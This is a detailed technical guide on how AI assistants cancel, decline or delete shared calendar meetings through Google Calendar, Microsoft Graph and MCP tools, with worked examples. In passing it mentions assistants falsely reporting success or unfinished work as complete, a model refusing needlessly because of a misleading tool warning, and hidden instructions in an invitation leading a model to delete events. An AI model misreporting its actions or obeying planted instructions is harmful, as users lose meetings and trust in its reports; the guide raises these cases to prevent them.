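A rule should have COUNT or UNTIL, but not both. Microsoft's *2.1.3.2.1.10 Recurrence Part*, from a specification of how Exchange handles iCalendar data, forbids the combination and treats a rule with neither as endless. An assistant that removes `COUNT=12` to switch to UNTIL, but then omits UNTIL, would turn a series of twelve reviews into an endless one. Exchange also has to fit incoming rules to its own patterns, and Microsoft's *2.1.3.2.2 Recurrence Templates* calls for software to fail gracefully on any rule that doesn't fit. Since Dev uses Outlook, it makes sense to change only the end of the rule.

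#### Ending a series in Outlook

In Graph, the `recurrence` field of the series master has a pattern and a range, and the assistant can change the end of the range:

```
PATCH /me/events/{series-master-id}
{
  "recurrence": {
    "pattern": { "type": "weekly", "interval": 1,
                 "daysOfWeek": ["tuesday"] },
    "range":   { "type": "endDate", "startDate": "2026-09-22",
                 "endDate": "2026-11-03" }     <- a date, with no UTC time
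  }
}
```

Because the end is a date, the assistant doesn't have to work out a UTC time. But Microsoft doesn't say in its event reference what attendees receive or whether exceptions remain after such a change.

The assistant could instead use `cancel` on each of the five remaining dates. Microsoft documents what that does, and Ana can add an explanation, but her four attendees would get five cancellations each, 20 messages in all. That is tolerable, but it would be unreasonable to cancel fifty dates this way, and a series without an end date could never be fully cancelled one occurrence at a time.

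#### When an attendee leaves from a given date

Ben can't shorten Ana's recurrence rule, so if he wants to leave after 3 November, his assistant has to decline the last five reviews one by one. Declining the series would be quicker, but it would also take him out of the four reviews in October and early November that he meant to attend. If the series had no end date, he would do better to ask Ana to take him off the later dates.

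### Cancelling all of it

To cancel the whole series, Ana's assistant deletes `rev52c1` in Google Calendar or calls `cancel` with the series master's ID in Graph. Attendees on other systems receive a CANCEL message without a RECURRENCE-ID, which according to Daboo covers the complete series and any exceptions.

The complete series includes the three reviews that have already taken place, so deleting it would probably remove 15 past entries as well as the 45 future ones. Losing the past entries wouldn't cause anyone to miss a meeting, but they may be the only record of who was invited, what was on the agenda and which documents went with each meeting.

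"Cancel the review, we don't need it any more" is a request about future meetings. Once a series has begun, shortening the rule to `COUNT=3` is the better way to carry it out, because this removes the same nine reviews and keeps the three past ones. However, attendees may get a notice of a changed meeting instead of a plain cancellation. Google doesn't describe the wording for this case, so Ana may want to write to the group herself. If the first review hasn't happened yet, or if she created the series by mistake, deleting the series is simpler.

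### Exceptions lost in a split

An assistant can end a series with one change, but it needs two to alter all the meetings from a given date onwards. Suppose Ana says, "Take Dev off the review from 10 November." Under Google's method, the assistant splits the series. It shortens the original recurrence rule so that the old series ends before 10 November, then creates a new series from that date with the same details but without Dev. Desruisseaux suggests a similar split for complicated series.

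The new series needs its own end. If the assistant copies `COUNT=12` from the original, the review continues until 26 January 2027, seven weeks longer than Ana planned. The correct value is 5. Google's sample code doesn't help, because its original series ends on 1 July and its replacement has no end.

Exceptions are a bigger problem because they are separate from the series data that the assistant copies. If Ana has moved the 24 November review to Wednesday and cancelled the one on 1 December, a new weekly series puts both back at 10:00 on Tuesday. Chloe might then turn up on 1 December for a meeting that Ana cancelled weeks earlier.

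The same loss can happen without a split. Daboo warns that when an organizer reschedules an entire series, any information specific to one date is lost unless the organizer's message explicitly includes it.

An assistant should therefore list the exceptions before it splits or replaces a series, and recreate them afterwards. Google includes them in its ordinary list of events. Graph puts changed occurrences in `exceptionOccurrences` and cancelled ones in `cancelledOccurrences`. According to Microsoft, Graph returns these two fields only if a program requests them by name when reading the series master by its identifier.

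Splitting the series to remove Dev is probably not worth the trouble. Only five reviews remain from 10 November onward, and the assistant can remove him from each one separately. The exceptions then stay as they are, and Ben, Chloe and Eva don't need a new invitation.

### Rule changes that succeed without taking effect

A split can also cause trouble later. In *Google Calendar API sometimes silently fails to update recurrence rules*, posted on a Google forum, Johnson reported that some requests to change a rule returned code 200 (success) and a valid event but left the rule unchanged. Only the event's version tag changed. Requests could still change other fields of the same events, and the rules of other events.

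Johnson later traced the problem to series that someone had edited with the option "this and future events". For each one, Google had created a second series, whose identifier was the original's followed by `_R` and the time of the split. After that, Google ignored any attempt to move the original series' UNTIL to a later date. Johnson thought it fairly sensible to refuse the change, since the two series would otherwise overlap, but argued that Google should return an error.

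The failure concerned extending a series, so it may not affect an assistant that is shortening one, but it is more likely to affect an assistant that tries to undo a shortening. This is one developer's account, and Google didn't confirm the explanation in the thread. The check is easy, though, so after changing a rule, the assistant should compare the `recurrence` field in the response with what it sent.

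Johnson also tried removing the rule and then adding the new one. Google accepted this but replaced every date in the series and discarded all the one-off changes. An assistant looking for a way around the first problem could easily find this workaround, wipe out Ana's exceptions and report success.

A split also makes "cancel the whole review" harder to carry out. Johnson found that cancelling the original series cancelled its replacement too. The same result is doubtful when a program has made the split itself with two separate requests, because the new series then has an unrelated identifier. In either case the API shows no link between the two series, so an assistant should search for others with the same title and attendees before it tells Ana that everything is cancelled. An identifier ending in `_R` and a time belongs to a series, so the assistant shouldn't treat it as the identifier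 of a single date.

### An attendee invited to one date only

Ana asks Finn to join only the 10 November review. That date becomes an exception with five attendees, while the series still has four. If Ana then asks who would be affected by cancelling the series, an assistant that reads only the series' attendee list will leave Finn out. It needs to include the attendees of every exception, and if she cancels the series, Finn should get a CANCEL message too.

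Splitting the series can also easily leave Finn out. A new series from 10 November would have the original four attendees, and unless the assistant adds him to that date again, he either loses his invitation or keeps an entry for a meeting that has been replaced.

On Finn's calendar, the review may look like part of a series, with a `recurringEventId` or `seriesMasterId`, even though he has no other dates from that series. His assistant may be unable to open the series, but that doesn't mean the meeting is gone. If he says "remove the weekly review", the assistant should decline the 10 November meeting and needn't ask whether he means one date or all of them.

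## Checking who still has the meeting, and repairing mistakes

A deletion can succeed on the user's calendar while other people still have the meeting on theirs. The assistant usually can't see those calendars, so it must infer what probably happened there and tell the user how much it knows.

Suppose Ana has a weekly review with Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eva. Ana, Ben and Chloe use Google Calendar, Dev uses Outlook, and Eva uses a CalDAV server. All four invitees have accepted, and Ana wants to cancel only the review on Tuesday 13 October.

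### Why an entry survives

The simplest cause is that the assistant deleted an attendee's copy. If it deleted the review from Ben's calendar, Ben has declined and everyone else still has the meeting, which is the correct result.

Another cause is a missing email. If Ana's assistant suppresses the cancellation email, the review stays on Dev's calendar. He may also get a reminder for the cancelled review, because Google shares the organizer's reminders with guests on other systems. Their calendar service may use different reminders, though.

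A cancelled meeting can stay on the calendar, marked "Canceled", as in Outlook or on a CalDAV server. The cancellation has still worked, but someone glancing at a crowded week on a phone could miss the word.

Chloe might also have an imported copy of the meeting, which Google doesn't update. Ana's cancellation removes the entry Chloe got by invitation but leaves the imported one. Copies in other programs can also become outdated. Elalj warns in the 2sync guide *How to cancel a Google Calendar event (desktop & mobile)* that a calendar exported once to another program keeps showing a cancelled meeting.

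According to Google, a deleted event may not disappear immediately from the user's other devices, and refreshing the calendar app speeds this up. If Ana still sees the review on her phone a minute later, the assistant should suggest a refresh before it tries to delete anything again.

#### When the organizer's account has gone

If Ana leaves her company and an administrator deletes her account, the remaining reviews can stay on the other calendars without an organizer. Ben can still remove his own copy. Dev can decline, but his answer would go to an address that probably no longer works.

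Google lets an organization's super administrator, its most powerful kind of account, move any of the organization's events to the trash. That may clear the reviews from Ben's and Chloe's calendars, though Google doesn't say what guests on other systems would be told. Somebody should write to Dev and Eva in any case.

A better solution is available if Ana kept the review on a secondary calendar, such as one for the team. According to Google, administrators have been able to use the API since June 2026 to transfer such a calendar to another user in the same organization. If they do this before closing Ana's account, the new owner can still cancel the reviews. The transfer doesn't cover her main calendar, so Ana or her administrator should choose a new organizer for meetings there before she leaves.

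An assistant working for Ben can't fix this itself. It can remove his copy and tell him, "The review is off your calendar, but Ana's account seems to be closed, so your administrator may need to remove it for the others."

### What Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eva see

To make the table more realistic, suppose Chloe has turned off calendar emails. The organizer can then cancel the review in three ways.

| | With emails (`all`) | "Don't send" on the website | No notifications through the API (`none`) |
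|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, Google Calendar | The entry disappears and he gets an email | The entry disappears without an email | The entry disappears without an email |
| Chloe, Google Calendar, emails off | The entry disappears without an email | The entry disappears without an email | The entry disappears without an email |
| Dev, Outlook | He gets an email, and the entry disappears or shows as cancelled | The same as with emails | The review still looks as if it is on |
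| Eva, CalDAV | She gets an email, and the entry changes if her system processes it | The same as with emails | The review still looks as if it is on |

Chloe's row matters because an assistant can ask for emails to everyone and still not reach her. In *Cancelling an event on Google Calendar not triggering email to guest*, on a Google forum, dkhotsom reported that guests who had turned off notifications got no updates, including cancellations. This agrees with Google's advice about invitations. Chloe's calendar will be correct, but she won't know about the change until she looks at it.

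The middle column is based on Google's 2018 announcement, which is better evidence than the 2sync guide's claim that the event stays on guests' calendars after someone chooses "Don't send". Google's current help page *Schedule an event with co-workers* also says that deleting an event removes it from every invitee's calendar, and mentions no condition about emails.

In a How-To Geek guide, Makvana warns that guests' calendar programs might still notify them of the cancellation after "Don't send" is selected. This is consistent with Google's explanation, since Dev and Eva still get an email.

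A program is less likely to leave people in the last column when the organizer uses Outlook. *Understanding `notify_participants` in the Calendar and Events API*, a thread on the forum of Nylas, a company that connects programs to several calendar services, includes a statement that Microsoft and iCloud don't support turning notifications off. The thread is about creating and updating events, so it is only indirect evidence about cancellations, but it is consistent with the lack of any such option in Microsoft Graph.

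### Rooms that stay booked

A meeting room in Google Calendar is an attendee with its own calendar. Cancelling the review should therefore also free the room, though Google's instructions for deleting an event don't mention rooms. If Ben only declines, the room correctly stays booked for the other four.

A room booked as a separate event is easier to overlook. When an organizer can't add a room to an event, Google may offer a shortcut that creates a duplicate event for the room, with no guests. Cancelling the review doesn't delete this duplicate, so the room stays booked. After a cancellation, the assistant should check Ana's calendar for a room-only event at the same time, and delete it too once it is sure the two events belong together.

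A room can also stay booked when the organizer labels a meeting as cancelled but leaves it on the calendar. Elalj suggests that someone who wants to keep a cancelled event visible should mark the time as free and put "[Canceled]" in the title. The event is still active in the calendar system, so the room presumably remains reserved.

A little evidence suggests that a room's copy of an event can differ from the organizer's. In the Google forum post *Is it expected that a Resource Calendar does not inherit an Organizer's visibility change*, a user asked why making an event public hadn't changed the room's copy when making it private had. The post is about visibility, not cancellation. Still, if the assistant can see the room's calendar, it is worth checking, because that takes one request and a colleague may need the room.

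### What a success code proves

A success code shows only that the calendar server accepted a request. The assistant may still have chosen the wrong copy or the wrong date, and Dev's system may not have changed his entry. For cancellations in Outlook, the server may not even have finished processing the request.

A programmer posting as Parapraxis described such a case in May 2017. A program that cancelled events through Graph received a 202 response and displayed a message that the appointment was cancelled, but the event was still on the calendar. Another user asked whether the programmer had read the event again. Microsoft has probably changed the service since then, but a 202 response still doesn't prove that the event is gone.

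Tools that sit between the assistant and the calendar can make the result look more certain than it is. In OpenWork Labs' *Delete/cancel a Google Calendar event after explicit confirmation*, the documentation of one such tool, the sample response contains these two lines:

```
"cancelled": true,        <- the calendar accepted the deletion
"sendUpdates": "none"     <- nobody got a notification
```

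If Ana's assistant read only the first line, it would tell her that the review was cancelled and leave Dev and Eva expecting it. It could make the same mistake after deleting an attendee's copy, if the tool returns the same value for that deletion.

A timeout is harder to interpret, because the server may have carried out the request without the assistant receiving the response. OpenWork Labs' *Cancel an Outlook meeting and notify attendees* says that after a timeout or an unclear response, programs should check the current state first and never repeat a change automatically. The assistant can safely repeat a read, but a repeated change might act on something the user has altered in the meantime.

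### Reading the calendar again

To check the result, the assistant reads the event from the user's calendar by its identifier. After Ana cancels the review of 13 October in Google Calendar, it should find this:

```
GET /calendars/primary/events/rev52c1_20261013T090000Z

"status": "cancelled"                           <- off Ana's calendar
"recurringEventId": "rev52c1"                   <- part of the series
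"originalStartTime":
  {"dateTime": "2026-10-13T10:00:00+01:00"}     <- the right Tuesday
```

Google guarantees only the event's identifier and the last two of these fields for a cancelled date, so a missing title or guest list doesn't indicate a problem. The assistant should then read the series, `rev52c1`, and the review of 20 October to check that both are still confirmed. Otherwise, it could miss that it had cancelled all nine remaining reviews, because the 13 October review would be gone in that case too.

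In Google Calendar, searching the day's events is a weaker check than reading the event by its identifier. Google normally leaves deleted single events out of its lists, but a search can also miss an event because the program used the wrong date or calendar. Reading by identifier returns the event even after deletion, although Google warns that deleted events eventually disappear for good.

In Outlook, the old identifier may stop working when the event moves to Deleted Items, so the assistant can list the day's events and check that the review is missing. Microsoft also offers a `delta` call that returns events added, deleted or updated within a range of dates on the user's main calendar. A deletion reported by this call is better evidence than an empty search. If the review is still there a few seconds after a 202 response, the assistant should wait and check again before concluding anything.

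| Operation | In Google Calendar | In Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Ana cancels one date | That date is `cancelled` and the next one is still on | That date is gone and the next one is still there |
| Ben declines | The event is still on and his response is `declined` | The entry is gone, or his response is `declined` |
| The assistant deletes Ben's copy | His copy is `cancelled` | The entry is gone |
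| Ana removes Dev | The guest list lacks Dev and the others' answers are unchanged | The attendee list lacks Dev |

Because `cancelled` can mean either a cancelled meeting or a deleted copy, the assistant has to remember whose calendar it changed and what role that person had.

#### Why the other copies stay out of sight

Google shows Ben's calendar to other people according to his sharing settings, so permission to cancel Ana's meeting doesn't include permission to read it. If he shares only whether he is free or busy, and he is busy on Tuesday at 10:00, the assistant can't tell whether he still has the review or has booked something else. If he is free, the review has probably gone from his calendar, though he may have marked the time as available. The assistant will normally have no access to Dev's calendar at another company, or to Eva's.

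The guest list on Ana's copy is useful after a decline or a repair because it shows answers to the invitation. But it won't show Dev's answers if Ana has turned off response emails. According to Google's *Suppress email responses to calendar invitations and updates* (2026), her delegate can also turn them off, and for a recurring meeting the choice applies to the whole series. Ana may therefore not remember or know that they are off.

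When it matters whether somebody knows about a cancellation, the assistant has to ask them. Ten minutes before the review, asking "Dev, can you confirm you've seen that today's 10:00 is off?" is more useful than any further request to the calendar. The assistant can also check Ana's inbox for a notice that the cancellation email wasn't delivered.

### What to tell the user

The assistant's final report should name the operation and say whether the meeting is still on. "Done" is too vague after almost any removal, and "I've removed the review" is as ambiguous as the original request, because it could mean that the assistant deleted a calendar entry or cancelled the meeting.

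| What the assistant did and checked | What it can tell the user |
|---|---|
| Deleted Ben's copy in Google Calendar | "Removed from your calendar. The meeting is still on, and Google tells Ana that you've declined." |
| Declined for Ben | "I've declined Tuesday's review for you. The others are still meeting." |
| Cancelled one date for Ana, with emails | "Tuesday's review is cancelled for all four attendees. The other eight reviews are still on." |
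| Cancelled it with `none` | "The review is off your calendar, but I didn't notify Dev and Eva. Shall I write to them?" |
| Removed Dev | "I've withdrawn Dev's invitation. Ben, Chloe and Eva are still invited." |
| Sent a request that timed out | "I couldn't confirm the cancellation. I'm checking whether the review is still on your calendar." |

Because Ana is the organizer, the assistant can tell her that the meeting is cancelled for all four attendees. It shouldn't say that all four know, because it can't see whether they do. If it used `none` by mistake, or an email bounced, it should tell her without waiting to be asked. It should also report an action only if the call succeeded, since agents sometimes report actions they never took.

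### Accepting a declined invitation again

Ben meant to skip 13 October, but his assistant declined the wrong week. If the entry for that week is still on his calendar, the assistant changes his answer back to "accepted", then declines 13 October. Ana may see a decline followed by an acceptance, so a short note such as "Sorry, wrong week" will help her.

If the assistant deleted Ben's copy, he can't restore it from the trash, because he had no edit access to Ana's calendar. He may be able to get it back by clicking "Yes" or "Maybe" in the invitation email, which always updates a guest's calendar. If he has lost the email too, Ana can remove him from the guest list and add him again, which Google suggests for guests who never received an invitation.

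In Outlook, a declined meeting usually disappears from the calendar, so the assistant may have no event left to accept. Unless Ben can find the original invitation, the simplest fix is to ask Ana for a new one.

The new answer should have the same scope as the wrong one. If the assistant declined the entire series, accepting the entire series puts Ben back, but it may also change his answer for a date he had declined earlier. The assistant should note his answers for individual dates before accepting and check them afterwards. It should also check that the meeting hasn't moved since the decline, or it could accept a time he can't make.

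### Restoring a cancelled meeting

Suppose the assistant has deleted Ana's whole series when she wanted to cancel only the 13 October meeting. Google keeps deleted events in the trash for 30 days, and anyone with edit access to the calendar can restore them on a computer. If the assistant has only the API, it may need to ask Ana to restore the series.

Deleting a whole series puts a single row in the trash, and restoring that row brings back all the dates the deletion removed. Dates deleted one at a time have separate rows. After restoring the series, the assistant can check the identifier and then cancel only 13 October.

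After Ana restores her entry, guests have to answer the invitation again, and a room that somebody else has booked in the meantime appears crossed out on the event. Fellow, which makes meeting software, says in its help pages that Google sends no notification when an organizer restores an event. Elalj's guide says that the event returns to the guests' calendars, which is plausible for Ben and Chloe. Dev and Eva depend on emails, so the event probably stays off their calendars until Ana sends an update.

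Dev's program should ignore that update if its SEQUENCE number is lower than the cancellation's. Google's event data includes a `sequence` field that a program can read and change, so the assistant can check the number before Ana relies on the new message.

A program may be able to restore a single event by setting its `status` back to `confirmed`, with `sendUpdates=all` so that guests get an email. Google keeps the details of deleted events on the organizer's calendar so that they can be restored, but it doesn't describe changing the status as a way to do this. A developer should therefore test it with guests on other systems.

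If Ana deletes dates by choosing "This and following events" on the website, Google doesn't put them in the trash, so she can't restore them from there. Shortening the recurrence rule through the API doesn't count as deleting an event either, so the assistant should save the old rule before changing it. Anyone with edit access can also empty the trash. When Google introduced the trash, it told administrators that they could trace events restored or removed from it in their audit logs (Google, 2015), so an administrator may be able to find out where a missing event went.

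### Sending the meeting anew

If Ana can't restore the review, the assistant has to recreate it. If she wanted to cancel only 13 October but lost every date from then on, the new series should start on 20 October and have eight dates. The assistant should also recreate any exceptions, and invite Finn to the 10 November meeting if he was due to attend.

Sending a new invitation is also the safer repair in Outlook. Cancelling moves Ana's entry to Deleted Items, but Microsoft doesn't say that moving it back would restore the meeting for anyone else. The other four have already received a cancellation, so Ana could be the only one with the meeting on her calendar, and it would look normal to her.

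If the assistant can still read the old entry, it can copy the title, time, description and attendees from it. For an online meeting, it should create a new link. In February 2026 Google warned developers that reusing a Google Meet code in a different event can cause access problems and show meeting details to the wrong people. Dev may still have the old entry, marked "Canceled", next to the new one, so the assistant should tell him in its message which link to use.

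If a request times out at this stage and the program repeats it, the result could be two new meetings. Google lets the program prevent this by choosing the new event's identifier. It has to differ from the deleted event's identifier, which may still be in use.

### Telling people about the mistake

Restored entries don't explain themselves. If the review is a week away, the assistant should repair the calendar first, so that the entry is there when people read the explanation. If it starts in half an hour, the message should go first. With Ana's approval, it could write:

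> "The Tuesday reviews were cancelled by mistake. Only the 13 October review is cancelled. The reviews continue from 20 October at 10:00. Please accept the new invitation when it arrives."

Chloe should get this directly because she has turned off calendar emails and would miss an update sent through the calendar. If the assistant made the mistake with `none`, Dev and Eva never learned of any cancellation, and a correction could confuse them. Their entries for the later dates are still correct, so they need to hear only that the 13 October meeting is cancelled.

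The opposite mistake is cancelling a meeting without some of the attendees finding out. Deleting the event again won't notify them, because Google will only return an error indicating that it has already been deleted. Ana can restore the event and delete it again with email notifications on, but messaging Dev and Eva to ask them to remove the entry is quicker and less likely to go wrong.

Suppose Ben removed the review from his own calendar and so told Chloe it was off. He needs to tell her that the meeting is still on. He only needs to change the calendar if he now wants to attend, by updating his response to the invitation.

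### What stays changed after people read the notice

The assistant can restore the 10:00 entry, but people may have already changed their plans. Eva may have promised the hour to a client, and Dev may have cancelled a train ticket or told his own team not to prepare. Ana should therefore ask whether everyone can still come rather than assume their earlier acceptances hold. If two of the four can't, moving the review may be better than restoring it.

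She also can't withdraw anything the cancellation revealed. If the assistant included the comment "We may be dropping this supplier", Dev has it in his mailbox at another company, and restoring the meeting doesn't remove it.

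## How calendar tools describe these operations to AI models

An AI model chooses a calendar operation based on developers' short descriptions of the available tools. It can't inspect the program that deletes an event, so if the descriptions leave out what a deletion does to other people, the model can rely only on its training. The wording can therefore affect whether an assistant declines a meeting for one person or cancels it for everyone.

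### What a model receives

Many assistants reach a calendar through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an AI model using an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. The assistant's software requests the list of tools from the server and gives it to the model. To act on a user's request, the model returns a tool's name and parameter values, and the server runs the operation.

A community project, taylorwilsdon's Google Workspace MCP Server, has a deletion tool with roughly this description:

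```
delete_event
Deletes an existing event.
  user_google_email   required
  event_id            required
  calendar_id         optional, "primary" by default
Returns: a confirmation message
```

The name and description help the model decide when to use the tool. Here they omit that deleting Ana's copy of the weekly review cancels it for five people, while deleting Ben's only declines it for him. The parameters limit what the model can choose. This tool has no notification setting, so the model can't request an email for Dev and Eva even if it has identified that they need one. The model bases its report to the user on the tool's result, which confirms only that the event is gone.

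Glama, a directory of MCP servers, rates such descriptions. Its entry *calendar delete event*, about another server's tool, criticizes the developer for not explaining when to cancel a meeting with the update tool instead of deleting it. The description does need guidance, but this distinction is doubtful for Google Calendar, where setting an event's status to "cancelled" probably has the same effect as deleting it. A model that followed such guidance could mistakenly treat cancelling as the milder option.

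Developers can also use a tool's description to direct the model to another tool. In Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the description of `list_events` tells models to use `search_events` for open-ended searches of the user's main calendar. But `search_events` isn't among the eight tools listed in Google's *Configure the Calendar MCP server*, so it may not be available to a model that follows the instruction.

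### "Cancel my next meeting" in Google's April instructions

Google released its Calendar MCP server as a developer preview on 22 April 2026. In that month's version of Google's *MCP Reference*, the description of `delete_event` directed models to use `respond_to_event` instead for cancelling or declining an event. Google listed "Cancel my next meeting" as an example request for `respond_to_event`, along with accepting an event and declining a meeting with Jane.

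Whether this works depends on who is asking. Suppose the next meeting is the weekly review.

| Request | Whose calendar | Tool that fits the April text | Result | What the user wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancel my next meeting" | Ben's | `respond_to_event` | Ben declines and the others meet | Yes |
| "Cancel my next meeting" | Ana's | `respond_to_event` | Ana declines and the others still meet | Probably not |
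| "Delete my next meeting" | Ben's | `delete_event` | His copy disappears and Ana learns that he has declined | Usually |
| "Delete my next meeting" | Ana's | `delete_event` | The meeting is off for all five | Unclear, so the assistant should ask first |

The advice is good for Ben because it prevents a model from treating "cancel" as a command he has no power to give. For Ana, it reverses the usual meanings of the two words. "Cancel" removes only her from the meeting, while "delete" calls it off for everyone. Because the "cancel" tool call succeeds, the assistant could tell Ana that the review is cancelled while four people still expect it at 10:00.

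If a model hasn't checked the user's role, following the advice makes the less harmful mistake more likely. But the model can check, because the event includes `organizer.self`. One more sentence in the description would have covered Ana's case: "If the calendar's owner is the organizer, `respond_to_event` does not cancel the meeting for the guests."

### Google's current calendar tools

The current edition of Google's *MCP Reference* no longer includes the tool descriptions. Developers retrieve them from the server with a `tools/list` request, so the wording a model receives can change without any change to the page. The page therefore doesn't show whether the April advice still applies. Developers can check by reading the list and then trying "cancel my next meeting" from two test accounts, one belonging to the organizer and one to an attendee. It makes sense to repeat the test occasionally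 while the server is still in preview.

Google now offers two sets of tools at separate addresses, a public one and a "self-mode" one, but doesn't explain "self-mode". The name might mean that the tools affect only the user's own calendar or attendance, which would suit an assistant that should never cancel meetings for other people. This is a guess, and a developer who wants that restriction would need to compare the two lists of tools before relying on it.

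#### Notifications and guest lists

The update tool's `notificationLevel` parameter can be `NONE`, `EXTERNAL_ONLY` or `ALL`, matching the three values of `sendUpdates` in the underlying API. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the default for updating an event is `ALL`, and Google gives the same default for creating one. This is an improvement on the API, which has no documented default.

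The same reference defines an unspecified level as one that "depends on the action", which doesn't quite fit a fixed default of `ALL`, so an assistant should set the level explicitly. For deletions, the developer should check in the `tools/list` result whether the tool has the parameter.

Removing one guest has become safer too. If Ana says "take Dev off the review", the assistant puts Dev's address in `removedAttendeeEmails`. With the underlying API, it would have to send back the rest of the guest list.

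#### Operations the update tool lacks

The update tool has no input for an event's status or its recurrence rule. An assistant with only these tools therefore can't end Ana's series after 3 November by shortening the rule. It could delete the last five meetings one at a time or suggest that she end the series on the website. Either is better than replacing the series with a shorter one, because everyone would have to respond to a new invitation.

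A model that finds no way to set the status might also type "Cancelled" into the title. The tool allows this, but changing the title wouldn't cancel the review.

The event the tool returns contains the organizer, the guest list and the event type, which are usually enough to determine the role. It doesn't contain `attendeesOmitted` or `privateCopy`. If the tools for reading events return the same fields, an assistant can't tell whether Google has shortened a guest list or an entry is cut off from the other copies. The assistant also gets no etag, so it can't make a change conditional on the event's version.

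#### Risk labels and confirmation

MCP tools can carry labels, called annotations, that describe their basic risks. Google explains that most assistants' software treats these labels as untrusted hints but can use them to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Google labels `update_event` as not destructive, which by its own definition means that the tool can only add things. Yet the tool can remove all four of Ana's attendees, which for them is the same as cancelling the meeting. Software that asks for confirmation only before destructive calls would remove them without asking.

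Google also labels the tool as not dealing with outside entities, although by default it emails every attendee, including Dev at another company. Developers should base their confirmation rules on what a call would change, which the labels are too coarse to show.

Google's setup guide for the server lists three permissions, all read-only, but `update_event` requires a broader one. A developer who follows the guide exactly should have an assistant that can find the review but can't change it, which is a sensible way to start testing.

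According to Google, its Workspace servers also return a form for a person to confirm "sensitive tool calls", even if an administrator has given the program access to other people's accounts. Google doesn't list the sensitive calls, so a developer needs to test whether cancelling a meeting is one of them. Google still advises users to review everything the assistant does. One reason is that an invitation from a stranger can contain hidden instructions, which a model might follow by deleting other events.

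#### The command-line tool

Google's *New* (2026), an announcement for Workspace developers, also mentions a command-line interface, a program that people and AI agents operate by typing commands. Cult of Claude's *Google Workspace Model Armor* reposts the introduction to this tool, `gws`, including a notice that the tool isn't an officially supported Google product. `gws` builds its commands from Google's machine-readable description of each API when it runs, rather than using a fixed list.

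Its calendar commands should therefore offer what the API offers, including changes to a recurrence rule and the choice of `sendUpdates`. An assistant could use them to end Ana's series in one step. The API's dangers would also apply, so the assistant should still set `sendUpdates` itself.

### Microsoft's separate tools for cancelling, declining and deleting

Microsoft gives each operation its own tool. Microsoft's *Work IQ Calendar reference (preview)* describes an MCP server for Outlook calendars with these four ways to take a meeting off:

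| Tool (short name) | What Microsoft says it does | Role it applies to | Who hears of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cancelEvent` | Cancels an event and notifies attendees | Not stated | The attendees |
| `declineEvent` | Declines an invitation | An invited person, by implication | The organizer, depending on `sendResponse` |
| `deleteEvent` | Deletes an event from a user's calendar | Not stated | Not stated |
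| `updateEvent` with `isCancelled` | Cancels if set to true | Not stated | Not stated |

When Ana says "cancel the review", a model that matches the verb to the tool's name chooses correctly. When Ben says "cancel my 10 o'clock", the same method leads to `cancelEvent`, which is wrong for him. The tools' full names contain the word "graph", so they presumably pass requests to Microsoft Graph, which doesn't allow an attendee to cancel a meeting. Google's April text therefore fails for Ana, and Microsoft's names fail for Ben. Microsoft's failure is preferable because Ben's assistant gets an error, while Ana's assistant in Google Calendar gets a success message for something she didn't ask for.

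After the error, the model can still try `isCancelled` and `deleteEvent`. Deleting would succeed, but it would remove the meeting only from Ben's calendar. The four descriptions include no instruction for attendees to decline instead of cancelling. Microsoft's summary of the server refers to accepting, declining and cancelling "invitations", which suggests that a guest can do all three.

The description of `deleteEvent` is more dangerous on Ana's calendar. Microsoft mentions notifying attendees for `cancelEvent` but not for `deleteEvent`, so a model comparing the two could reasonably conclude that deleting notifies no one. If Ana says, "Just get it off my calendar, no need to bother anyone," the model would then choose `deleteEvent`, and Graph would send the other four a cancellation. Adding one clause about this would probably prevent more harm than anything else in the reference.

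All four tools also accept an optional `userId`, which identifies whose calendar to use. For someone like Chloe, who manages Ana's calendar as well as her own, this value determines whether the assistant works on an organizer's copy of a meeting or an attendee's. A model has to set it correctly before it can choose the right tool.

#### Ten general tools

Microsoft has since documented a broader server. Microsoft's *Work IQ MCP tool reference (preview)* lists ten tools for the whole of Microsoft 365, none of them specific to calendars. The model gives a general tool a path, which identifies an item or an action in Microsoft Graph. Ana's assistant could call off the budget meeting in two ways:

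```
do_action       /me/events/{ana-event-id}/cancel    <- can include a comment
delete_entity   /me/events/{ana-event-id}           <- cannot
```

Microsoft describes `delete_entity` as deleting an entity and gives deleting an email as its example. The same tool, with the same description, can remove a newsletter from an inbox or cancel a meeting of five people. Microsoft describes `do_action` as being for operations with side effects, such as sending mail or moving items, and doesn't mention meetings in that description.

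The model can look up paths and data formats while it works. Microsoft says this saves the model from loading large definitions in advance. That is a fair reason, since a server for all of Microsoft 365 would otherwise need hundreds of descriptions. But the two lookup tools cover only operations that fetch, create or update, so they may not help a model find `cancel` and `decline`. In that case, the model must have learned of them in training.

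A general tool also makes permission settings less precise. If an assistant's software lets Ana approve tools by name, allowing `delete_entity` for old emails allows it for meetings too. To prevent this, the developer has to make the software check the path as well and require confirmation for anything under `/events/`.

The server returns at most 25 items from a list by default, and at most 100 if the model asks for more. An assistant told to clear Ana's fortnight could therefore work through 25 entries and report that it had finished while others remained. It should check whether the response includes a link to further results.

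### Community servers

Independent developers have written many calendar servers, and very short tool descriptions are common. LangChain describes its tool with the sentence "Use this tool to delete an event." The *calendar_event_delete* tool, written by a developer called rajool and listed on Glama, has an even shorter description, "Delete an event." The tool has a notification setting, but the default is `none`, so a model that doesn't change it could cancel Ana's budget meeting without notifying Dev and Eva. Glama gives the description two points out of five for behaviour, partly because it omits side effects such as notifications.

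Metorial, a company that connects AI agents to other services, warns in its description that deleting a recurring event removes the entire series unless the model supplies the identifier of a single date. Few descriptions include this warning, which is the right one for a user who wants to skip one week, but it doesn't mention any effect on other people.

MCPBundles, another provider, does mention them. Its description warns that the action can't be undone and that all attendees will see the event as cancelled. This is roughly true of deleting Ana's copy but false of deleting Ben's. A cautious model might refuse to remove the review from Ben's calendar because the warning implies that this would cancel it for his colleagues. If Ben did want the meeting called off, a model could wrongly conclude from the same warning that deleting his copy would cancel it for everyone. The warning would be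 accurate if it began with "If the user organizes the meeting".

Little Bear Apps, whose Outlook tool was mentioned earlier, combines declining, cancelling and deleting in a single tool, `manage-event`, with a parameter for the action. The company warns that deleting a meeting the user organized notifies the attendees, a warning missing from Microsoft's `deleteEvent`. It also lets an administrator restrict whom the assistant may email. If an update would invite even one blocked address, the server refuses the entire update. But the server doesn't check the list when the assistant declines, cancels or deletes a meeting, so an assistant that isn't allowed to invite Dev could still send him a cancellation.

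### Previews before a deletion

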